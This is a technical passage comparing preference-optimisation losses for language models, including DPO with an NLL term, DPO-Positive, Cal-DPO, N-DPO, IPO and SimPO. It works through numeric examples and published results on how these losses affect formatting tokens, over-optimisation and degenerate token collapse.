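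Cho and colleagues credit the combination to three papers from 2024, including Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. SLiC-HF, which Liu and colleagues describe as concurrent with DPO, already paired a ranking loss with a supervised term. Its ranking loss falls to zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by a set number of nats, while the supervised term continues to apply. Meta used an $\alpha$ of 0.2 for Llama 3.

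The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on whether the code sums the NLL over tokens or averages it. For a 200-token response, averaging makes the NLL term's upward push 200 times weaker. The table gives that term's share of the total upward push on such a response at $\beta = 0.1$.

| NLL term | Start of training | Margin of 14.45 nats | Margin of 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, $\alpha = 1$ | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |
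| Summed, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 80% | 91% | 99.7% |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 1$ | 9% | 21% | 88% |
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2% | 5% | 60% |

The share grows because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin widens, while $\alpha$ stays the same. Preference training therefore becomes more like SFT on the chosen responses. With a summed term and $\alpha = 1$, it is close to SFT from the first step.

Cho and colleagues make the same argument and illustrate it by mapping the loss for a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaved much like DPO's. At 1, it favoured raising the chosen response's probability, as intended, but at 10 it drew the model far from its reference. When they trained for 100 epochs on a small dataset, the NLL term drove the chosen response's probability towards 100% and, like plain DPO, moved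 the model far from the reference.

Ordinary training produced smaller differences. On IFEval, the small Qwen model followed every instruction on 107 of the 541 prompts with the NLL term and on 101 without it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 369 and 362. On school maths, the small model's accuracy fell from 27.45% to 26.91%. Each result comes from a single run, so none of these differences is strong evidence by itself.

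### DPO-Positive

The NLL term pushes the chosen response up even when its probability has already risen. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug*, adds a penalty only while the response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g_w - g_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-g_w)\big]\Big)$$

In the worked example of the DPO loss, the changes in log-probability were $g_w = -11.90$ and $g_l = -26.35$, which gave a margin of 14.45 nats and a loss of 0.21 at $\beta = 0.1$. With an illustrative penalty weight of $\lambda = 5$, the expression in square brackets becomes

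$$14.45 - 5 \times 11.90 = -45.05$$

and the loss rises to about 4.5, far above the untrained model's 0.69. At the same margin, the chosen response could lose at most 2.9 nats before the loss exceeded its starting value.

While the penalty is active, the upward push on the chosen response is $1 + \lambda$ times the downward push on the rejected one, which is six times here. Once the chosen response regains its original probability, the loss is plain DPO again. If DPO tends to lower the chosen response's probability, that probability should settle near its starting value. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy model, where one chosen response ended at almost exactly its starting probability while responses outside the data became more probable.

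Like Gate-DPO and Bounded-DPO, the penalty is calculated only from the probability of the whole response, so gains on other tokens can offset a collapse in the probability of a closing brace.

On IFEval, DPO-Positive raised the number of prompts followed from 101 to 109 for the small Qwen model and from 362 to 364 for the larger one. At least one open recipe, for the Polish language model Bielik, uses DPO-Positive. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers chose it after trying several methods, including DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, and used more than 72,000 examples. They were concerned that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response when it differs little from the rejected one.

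*mDPO* (2024), which trains models that read images as well as text, uses a smoother version. It adds the term $-\log\sigma(\beta g_w - \delta)$, where $\delta$ sets the level the chosen response should exceed. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the added push starts at 0.05. It approaches 0.1 as the chosen response loses probability and zero as it gains probability. Unlike the NLL term, it never exceeds twice DPO's initial push.

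### Fixed targets for both responses

Cal-DPO, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, introduced, gives each response its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(g_w - g_l) + \Big(g_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(g_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives the +5 and −5 nat targets used in the comparison with Gate-DPO. At the start of training, each squared term pushes with a strength of 10, compared with 0.5 for the preference term, so the loss mainly steers the two responses towards their targets. If the rejected response falls below its target, the loss pushes it back up.

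The table compares the losses on the three outcomes from the earlier example. The NLL columns use $\alpha = 0.2$ and count only the change in NLL since the start.

| Change in chosen / rejected (nats) | DPO | NLL, summed | NLL, averaged over 200 tokens | DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50.7 |
| +2.00 / −12.45 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 64.5 |
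| −11.90 / −26.35 | 0.21 | 2.59 | 0.22 | 4.52 | 741 |
| −100.00 / −114.45 | 0.21 | 20.2 | 0.31 | 48.6 | 23,004 |

The averaged NLL term ranks the outcomes correctly but still scores the worst one as an improvement on the untrained model. By contrast, Cal-DPO scores even the first outcome, in which the chosen response gained probability, as slightly worse than the untrained model, because the rejected response's probability fell well below its target.

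A fixed target suits long chat answers better than short structured ones. If a JSON object has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.97, the object's log-probability is −0.61 nats and can rise by at most 0.61 nats. A target of +5 is therefore unreachable, and the squared term keeps pushing the log-probability up with most of its initial strength.

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. Its IFEval score rose from 3.21 after SFT to 10.49 after DPO and 21.72 after Cal-DPO. On school maths, DPO lowered the score from 28.13 to 21.76, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.87. They also had GPT-4 compare answers with those of the SFT model and with the chosen responses. The average win rates were:

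| Method | Summaries (TL;DR) | Dialogue (Anthropic-HH) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.40 | 64.34 |
| DPO with NLL term | 62.31 | 60.31 |
| DPO-Positive | 65.89 | 63.34 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.49 | 69.07 |

The NLL term lowered both win rates, and DPO-Positive improved only one. Preventing displacement evidently doesn't guarantee better answers, although Cal-DPO did both here. In Mouiche and Bahi's test on Pythia, however, the chosen responses gained only about one of the intended five nats.

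### A fixed total for the pair

N-DPO, which Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, proposed, tries to hold the combined probability of the two responses steady. It uses the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, written $\bar\pi$, and adds this penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

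Suppose the means start at 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.3, the total stays at 0.9 and the penalty is zero. If both means halve instead, the penalty is $0.48\lambda$. The penalty is meant to ensure that whatever the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one and not to text outside the data. It also applies when the total rises, so it can push the chosen response down if the rejected one hasn't fallen.

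The penalty is mild at the published values of $\lambda$, which range from 0.025 to 0.1. If the falls of 11.90 and 26.35 nats are each spread over 200 tokens, the total drops by about 9%, which adds only 0.0004 to the loss at $\lambda = 0.05$.

Im and colleagues compared the methods on three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

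| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, benchmarks | OLMo-7B, AlpacaEval | OLMo-7B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 | – |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| DPO with NLL term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
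| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

N-DPO beat DPO in all six columns. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement, because N-DPO also normalises for length and used about three times DPO's learning rate. In a separate test, removing only the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Absolute scores differ between the two tests, so comparisons within each test are safer.

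DPO-Positive left the Mistral and OLMo models almost where they started on AlpacaEval, as one would expect from too strong a penalty. The NLL term did much worse on Llama and OLMo. However, the paper doesn't state the term's weight, and its tables give two different scores for this method with Llama on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.43 and 93.52. The results therefore suggest that the term needs careful tuning, but they aren't enough to judge the term itself.

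The paper's token measurements bear more directly on formatting. After DPO on Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each response had typically lost about 10. On OLMo, 1,016 of 55,261 tokens lost more than 2 nats. Of these, 200 were whitespace, almost all line breaks, and 37 were the end-of-text token. A loss of 2 nats would reduce a line break's probability from 0.90 to 0.12. Im and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, so some of these tokens may have been unlikely before training.

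They conclude that N-DPO mitigates these extreme losses, and on Llama it did. On OLMo, the worst single loss halved from 57 to 28 nats, but 2,764 tokens lost more than 2.4 nats, including 249 whitespace tokens and 58 end-of-text tokens. On Mistral, the worst loss grew from 23 to 40 nats. The higher learning rate may be responsible. Adding the same penalty to SimPO worked better for line breaks on OLMo. The number of whitespace tokens that lost more than 2 nats fell from 139 to 22, again at a higher learning rate. The number of such end-of-text tokens hardly changed, from 10 to 9. But this model's benchmark average fell by 4.81 points, compared with 0.73 under plain SimPO.

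### A penalty on individual low-probability tokens

All these methods can miss a single low-probability token in an otherwise probable response. PVminerLLM2 (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a supervised penalty only to tokens in the chosen response that fall below a probability threshold. The model takes a patient's message and returns a JSON list with a code, a sub-code and a quoted span of text for each item it finds.

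Fodeh and colleagues build each preference pair from the correct annotation. They create the rejected response by swapping a label for one that the SFT model often confuses with it, deleting an item, or inserting a false one. Both responses remain valid JSON, so the preference data contains no formatting errors.

The penalty averages the NLL over the selected tokens, $S$, with a weight $w_t$ for each:

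$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stab}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in S} w_t\,(-\log p_t)}{\sum_{t \in S} w_t}$$

With this average, if one token out of 200 is below the threshold, it receives the whole push, 200 times as much as in an average over all tokens. A collapsed closing brace needs this concentrated push. In the full method, however, the weights are positive only for codes, sub-codes and spans. Brackets, field names and other JSON scaffolding get a weight of zero, so neither the preference loss nor the penalty covers them.

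The threshold is also ambiguous. The published formula compares a token's log-probability with 0.66. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so under this formula the penalty always applies and amounts to a weighted NLL term. If 0.66 is meant as a probability, the penalty applies only to tokens with a probability below 0.66.

The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Codes | Sub-codes | Spans |
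|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.97 | 71.96 | 84.80 |
| DPO | 70.24 | 64.44 | 83.27 |
| Cal-DPO | 66.80 | 65.76 | 82.90 |
| DPO-Positive | 72.43 | 69.07 | 84.91 |
| DPO with the token penalty | 77.88 | 74.35 | 84.13 |
| PVminerLLM2 | 81.40 | 75.46 | 85.54 |

The token penalty alone more than recovered DPO's losses on codes and sub-codes. Without the token weights, this penalty presumably also covers the JSON scaffolding, so part of the recovery could come from better formatting. The full method adds those weights and gives more influence to examples with rare codes. It also improved on SFT for three Llama models, though the 70-billion-parameter model gained only 0.59 points on codes.

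Fodeh and colleagues conclude that falling token probabilities were the main cause of DPO's poor results. Their ablation supports this, but it didn't include a run with an ordinary NLL term, which could have had the same effect. They also measured only F1 and didn't count invalid outputs separately. They describe the evaluated outputs as schema-constrained JSON. If the decoder enforced that schema, malformed output could not have appeared.

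### Choosing the weight

The condition for gradient entanglement gives a rough idea of the weight needed. Let $R = \nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l / \|\nabla_w\|^2$ be the overlap of the two gradients relative to the squared length of the chosen one, and let $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ be DPO's current weight on the pair. In one small step of plain gradient descent on that pair, a summed NLL term raises the chosen response if

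$$\alpha > c\,(R - 1)$$

With $R = 1.5$ and $c = 0.05$, this requires an $\alpha$ above 0.025. With averaging over 200 tokens, the threshold rises to 5. A weight of 0.2 is therefore eight times the threshold for this pair in the first case, but only a twenty-fifth of it in the second. DPO-Positive needs $\lambda > R - 1$ while its penalty is active, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.5 here.

The overlap differs from pair to pair and changes during training, so the formula gives only a starting point. A team can run short trials with weights spaced about a factor of three apart. A sensible choice is the smallest weight at which the log-probability of held-out chosen responses does not fall. The team should track structural tokens separately, because sharp drops in a few of them can barely change the total. If several settings give similar results, the team should choose the one with the largest share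 of outputs that parse.

If the NLL term has too large a weight, the model becomes worse at separating chosen from rejected responses. In the tests by Im and colleagues, DPO gave the chosen response the higher length-normalised score in 74.71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs on Llama. Adding the NLL term reduced this to 37.67%, which is worse than guessing. If a control run of plain SFT on the same chosen responses produces outputs that are just as good, the rejected responses are contributing nothing. In the therapy dialogues they contributed a good deal, since DPO removed much more of the unwanted agreement than further SFT on the chosen replies did.

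## Limiting how hard and how long the loss pushes

With any preference loss, how far the probability of rejected tokens falls in practice depends largely on the number of training steps, the learning rate, and the constants that set the target gap between chosen and rejected responses. A team can change these settings without changing the data or the loss formula.

### Beta, target margin and learning rate

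DPO's push on a pair falls to about 1% of its initial strength when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5. That happens at a margin $\Delta$ of 10 nats if $\beta$ is 0.5, 50 nats if it is 0.1 and 500 nats if it is 0.01. Lowering $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, but optimisers such as Adam largely cancel that change, so a lower $\beta$ mainly makes the loss push for longer.

Meng and colleagues measured how far models moved from their starting point on held-out chosen responses. A higher $\beta$ reduced the movement for both DPO and SimPO, but the best value depended on the model. On a Mistral-7B model trained only with basic SFT, a lower $\beta$ could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score despite the larger movement, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with a $\beta$ of 10. They suspect that staying close to a weak starting model has little benefit.

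SimPO's target gap $\gamma$ has a similar trade-off. As Meng and colleagues raised it, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell. The chosen responses also became less probable, which they say can lead to degeneration. Setting $\gamma$ to zero also lowered the score, from 21.5 to 16.8 on the base Mistral model and from 32.1 to 30.9 on the instruction-tuned one.

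Removing SimPO's length normalisation did more harm. The scores dropped to 11.9 and 19.1, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token has a log-probability of −1 nat. SimPO compares averages, which are equal here, so it starts from a gap of zero. Without normalisation it compares sums of −300 and −200, so the chosen answer starts 100 nats behind, and the loss pushes at almost full strength until it has made long answers much more probable. DPO also uses sums, but it measures them against the reference model and so starts from zero.

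The SimPO developers consider the learning rate the most critical setting. They warn that a large one, such as $10^{-5}$, can make a model write incoherent sentences or completely repetitive answers, and they recommend trying $3\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. Even $10^{-6}$ isn't safe for every loss and dataset. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's tests, DPO at that rate left more than a third of the answers invalid.

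### Over-optimisation

If preference training continues for long enough, the model's text can get worse while the loss keeps improving, which researchers call over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

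The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. Runs with a low $\beta$ often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held out better. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the win rates roughly followed

$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the setting. This curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and beyond that point further movement costs quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the hump is better established than its exact shape.

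Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly indicated where the peak was. For DPO and SLiC, both were almost unrelated to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

A falling chosen log-probability was an equally poor warning sign by itself. The reference model has usually already been trained to imitate the chosen responses, so almost any change from it makes them less probable on average. In these experiments, the win rate rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and declined only later. This supports the view that a moderate drop in their probability is a normal part of training.

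The same study uses a small example to show why the loss can't be used to locate the peak. In it, there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is at its minimum when the model splits its probability equally between these two answers, but it can be just as low when the model puts nearly all its probability on the third, which no rater saw.

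According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), adding a supervised term to DPO gives a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation. The paper also proposes an ensemble-based method whose guarantee holds without knowing how the data was generated. These guarantees cover the quality of whole responses, not formatting details such as brackets. It therefore makes sense to save several checkpoints within the first pass through the data and choose among them with output tests. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's best-scoring run, the share of runaway answers grew fivefold in the second half of training.

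### IPO's finite target

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced, replaces DPO's endless push with a target for the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. The table shows the push towards a wider margin as a share of its initial strength. Negative values mean that the loss narrows the margin.

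| Margin (nats) | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 76% | 0 |
| 14.45 | 38% | −189% |
| 50 | 1.3% | −900% |

When every rater prefers the same answer, IPO's optimum is 5 nats, while DPO has no finite optimum. When nine in ten prefer it, IPO's optimum drops only to 4 nats, while DPO's is 22. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes DPO's behaviour to the lack of a reward model, which would have regularised training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the related reason that DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can outweigh the pull towards the reference, while IPO uses preference probabilities, which can't exceed one.

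Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference model and suffered less from over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model. But SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss has no gradient once the margin reaches $1/\beta$, which was also the target margin in their version of IPO. A finite stopping point therefore can't fully explain IPO's advantage. One difference is that IPO reduces a margin that overshoots the target, whereas SLiC leaves it unchanged.

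This pull harms formatting because it lowers the chosen response's probability and raises the rejected one's. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities without keeping either one near its starting value. For example, if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 100 nats and the rejected one's by 105, the 5-nat target is met exactly. These weaknesses may help explain why IPO kept the format so poorly in the multiple-choice comparison, though nobody has tested that.

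The target can also be too small to correct a strong preference for the wrong answer. By the analysis in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 nats higher than the chosen one, meeting the IPO target exactly at $\beta = 0.1$ still leaves the rejected response 3 nats ahead.

### A shift that the loss barely registers

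Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, looked inside models that had trained for too long. They mostly used a loss that ranks several responses at once. For four responses in order of preference, with $s_k$ as the average log-probability per token of the $k$-th, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \log \frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{4} e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The method compares the best of four responses with the other three, then the second with the remaining two, and then the third with the last. With only two responses, it becomes SimPO without the target gap. The first dataset had 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ordered by how severe the physical consequences would be. The second was UltraFeedback.

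They compared the final hidden state at each position, $h_t$, with that of the untrained base model. The common-mode offset is the average difference over the $T$ positions of a response, averaged again over a set of rejected responses:

$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h_t - h_t^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The residual at a position is what remains after subtracting the offset $\bar{b}$. Since the logits are $Wh$, the offset adds the same vector, $W\bar{b}$, to the logits at every position.

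If the base model gives a token a probability of one in a billion everywhere and the offset raises its logit by 25, the model will write that token 98.6% of the time. Softmax divides the probability of every other token by 73, which lowers its log-probability by 4.29 nats. Average log-probabilities of −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one would become −5.29 and −5.49. The gap is still 0.2 nats, so a loss that depends only on the gap doesn't change.

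In a real model the cancellation is only approximate, because the same shift affects each token slightly differently. Li and colleagues measured the remainder by adding the trained offset to the base model's hidden states. In four collapsing runs, the chosen and rejected responses both lost 15 to 65 nats per token, while the gap between them moved by 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list. The offsets of chosen and rejected responses pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

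The cancellation explains why so little limits the offset, but not what causes it. A control run with only supervised training also produced an offset shared by chosen and rejected responses, but that offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no token came to dominate. The ranking loss therefore seems to determine the offset's direction, and so which token's logit rises most.

### Collapse behind a good ranking score

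The main run used the driving lists to train adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model, on Llama-2-7B. The trained model gave the best answer the highest score on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but within 504 training steps, 96% of the answers sampled from it were degenerate, nearly all of them repeating the token `textt`. By then, 89% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens at the positions of rejected responses had gone to `textt`.

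Li and colleagues call a token that takes most of this released probability a vocabulary well. These tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's preferred token, so this differs from the squeezing effect, which favours tokens that were already likely.

They repeated the experiment on 17 base-model lineages with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original budget of 504 steps:

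| Smallest tested budget with a collapse | Base models |
|---|---|
| 504 steps | LLaMA-1-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Three times as many | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-3-7B |
| Six times as many | TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, OLMo-2-7B |
| No collapse | Llama-3.2-3B (up to six times), Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini (up to three times) |

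Twelve of the fourteen models formed a well. Of the other two, Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of the word "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". In OLMo-3-7B, the well was a formatting token, a quotation mark with four line breaks.

A well counts as collapse here even if most of the text still looks normal. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 8% to 21% of the samples were degenerate. By the stricter standard that most samples must repeat or cycle through one word, eleven of the seventeen collapsed. Repetition counts miss some wells, either because they appear only after the visible answer ends or because their text keeps changing its surface form.

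Extreme suppression of rejected text doesn't always ruin what a model writes. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception, because its samples stayed almost as fluent as the base model's even though the log-probability of its rejected responses fell by over 30 nats per token.

The collapse also occurred when Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B instead of adapters. Its timing followed the learning rate summed over all steps. Two early runs collapsed when the sum reached about $1.7\times10^{-4}$, which a constant rate of $10^{-6}$ would reach in 170 steps and $5\times10^{-7}$ in 340. Schedules that raise the rate gradually and then lower it take longer. Li and colleagues used these runs to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. Halving the learning rate may therefore only postpone the collapse if training then runs for twice as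 long.

### Four tests of cause

An offset could be a by-product of collapse, so Li and colleagues intervened on it in four ways.

Adding only the offset to the base model's hidden states made the well token the most likely token at nearly every rejected position, while adding only the residual rarely did.

Next they subtracted the current offset from the hidden states at each step before scoring the rejected responses, a method they call centring. Pointing the offset at one token then no longer reduced the loss. On the main Llama-2 run, the offset kept most of its length but turned in another direction, and a well did not form.

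Injecting the trained offset into an untreated base model made the well token take over on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same length did not. Removing the part of the offset that pointed at the well token made the model collapse onto a different token.

Finally they removed the offset from the collapsed model while it was writing, on 60 held-out prompts:

| Subtracted from the logits | Degenerate answers | Chosen log-probability per token |
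|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.37 |
| Only the well token's increase | 22% | −8.73 |
| The eight largest increases | 65% | −7.17 |
| Half of the offset's effect | 0% | −4.70 |
| All of the offset's effect | 7% | −5.34 |

The injection and removal tests are especially convincing because they turn the collapse on and off without further training, which establishes that the offset caused it in these runs. After removal, the model stopped looping and continued the text normally, but a parser still couldn't use the output because it lacked the required answer format, which the run had never taught the model.

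### The dose

The offset takes over at a position when it helps the well token by more than the base model prefers its own top token. Li and colleagues define the dose at position $t$ as

$$D_t = \frac{g_t}{m_t}$$

where $g_t$ is the advantage in logits that the offset gives the well token, and $m_t$ is the base gap, the amount by which the base model prefers its top token. Return to the token with a probability of one in a billion, and suppose the base model's top token has 0.90. The base gap is $\log(0.90/10^{-9}) \approx 20.6$.

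| Gain | Dose | Probability of the rare token | Probability of the former top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.002% | 90% |
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 33% | 61% |
| 25 | 1.21 | 98.6% | 1.2% |

The output shows almost no change until the dose approaches one, and then it changes abruptly. The real runs behaved similarly. In most of the lineages that Li and colleagues traced closely, the well token went from under 10% of rejected positions to a majority within 100 steps.

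A median dose above one appears to be necessary for the well token to lead at most rejected positions. In 510 snapshots taken during training, it never did so while the median dose was below one. A dose above one isn't sufficient, because the dose leaves out the residual, which can work against the offset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the token `e` reached 2.75, but the token led at only 29% of rejected positions and the samples remained fluent.

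### Where each loss stops pushing

To explain why some losses produce a larger dose, Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the two responses must be, per token, before the loss stops pushing. They call this gap the loss's demand. They set the stopping point at a scaled margin of 5, where about 1% of the push is left.

For their per-token loss with $\beta = 0.12$, the demand is

$$\frac{5}{0.12} \approx 42 \text{ nats per token}$$

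SimPO must also clear its target gap. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ this gives

$$\frac{5}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5} = 2.4 \text{ nats per token}$$

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of the whole response, so its required margin is spread over all the tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$ and responses of 182 tokens, the average in their UltraFeedback pairs, the demand is

$$\frac{5}{0.1 \times 182} \approx 0.3 \text{ nats per token}$$

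The median base gap for the UltraFeedback well token was 17.5 nats, far below the first figure and far above the other two. The table shows the UltraFeedback results. The models are Llama-2-7B with adapters unless otherwise marked in the first column, and a budget of 3 means three times as many steps. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

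| Loss | Budget | Demand | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | 1 | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token loss with a reference model | 1 | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 1 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
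| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO did best by a wide margin, with few degenerate samples and stable quality even after three times the budget. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse, so the reference model can't be why DPO did better.

SimPO from a base model did badly in a different way at the normal budget. Its samples seldom repeated themselves but turned into strings of unrelated words, which Li and colleagues call diffuse degradation. This can be detected from the earlier model's log-probability of the samples, but not from repetition counts. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model didn't reproduce the damage, so something other than the offset must have caused it.

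The damage was milder when SimPO started from its developers' own SFT model with their published settings. At the normal budget, the answers improved on the starting model's. With three times the budget, they lost to the starting model's on about two prompts in three, but that run made nine passes over the data, so it is more of a stress test than a normal recipe. A well did not form at either budget. This setup also used a different model and learning rate, so it is hard to credit the milder damage to SFT alone. Measurements of the base gaps suggest that SFT would delay a well but not prevent it.

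Two other sources suggest that SimPO may damage output formatting. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reports a 37.1% regression in structured output generation after SimPO training, alongside large gains in instruction-following. The figure comes from a mechanistic comparison of models, so it shouldn't be read as a fall in the share of valid outputs. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a second-hand summary of the project, says the project's later Llama 3 models may do poorly at structured output because of forgetting.

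Demand ranks the usual recipes correctly, but it doesn't explain every result. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with a $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, where the same formula gives a demand of about 92 nats per token, but the dose stayed below one. Their per-token loss with $\beta = 10$ has a demand of only 0.5 nats, close to that of ordinary DPO, but it produced diffuse degradation. SimPO's demand was far below the base gap, yet its dose exceeded one after long enough training.

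The therapy dialogues are another awkward case, because SimPO's output stayed clean in that short run even though its demand was over 60 nats per token at the $\beta$ of 0.08 that Lai and colleagues used. A team can use a high demand to judge how long the pressure will last, but not how soon the damage will appear.

The formula still shows why SimPO needs a larger $\beta$ than DPO. At DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, SimPO's demand would be at least 50 nats per token. The formula also shows that DPO's low demand depends on long responses. For a 20-token JSON object, DPO's demand is $5/(0.1 \times 20) = 2.5$ nats per token, about the same as SimPO's. DPO's good record on chat answers may therefore not carry over to short structured outputs.

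### Controlling the offset

Li and colleagues' remedy keeps the centring and adds one or two penalties. The norm penalty, $\lambda\|\bar{b}\|$, keeps the offset short. The loudness penalty limits the largest increase that the offset gives to any token in the vocabulary, using a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\lambda\,\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar{b})_v/\kappa}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how closely this follows the true maximum. On the driving lists, the remedy also includes an NLL term with a weight of 1. The table first shows results at or beyond the budget at which each untreated model collapsed, then results for three methods that protect the chosen response without controlling the offset.

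| Model and method | Steps | Released probability on one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, centring and loudness penalty | 1,512 | 19.8% | 6–12% |
| Mistral-7B, centring and both penalties | 504 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, centring and both penalties | 1,512 | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, centring and both penalties | 1,512 | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, NLL term only | 1,512 | 70.6% | 2.0% |
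| Llama-2-7B, N-DPO | 1,512 | 78.1% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO-Positive | 1,512 | 81.4% | 24.3% |

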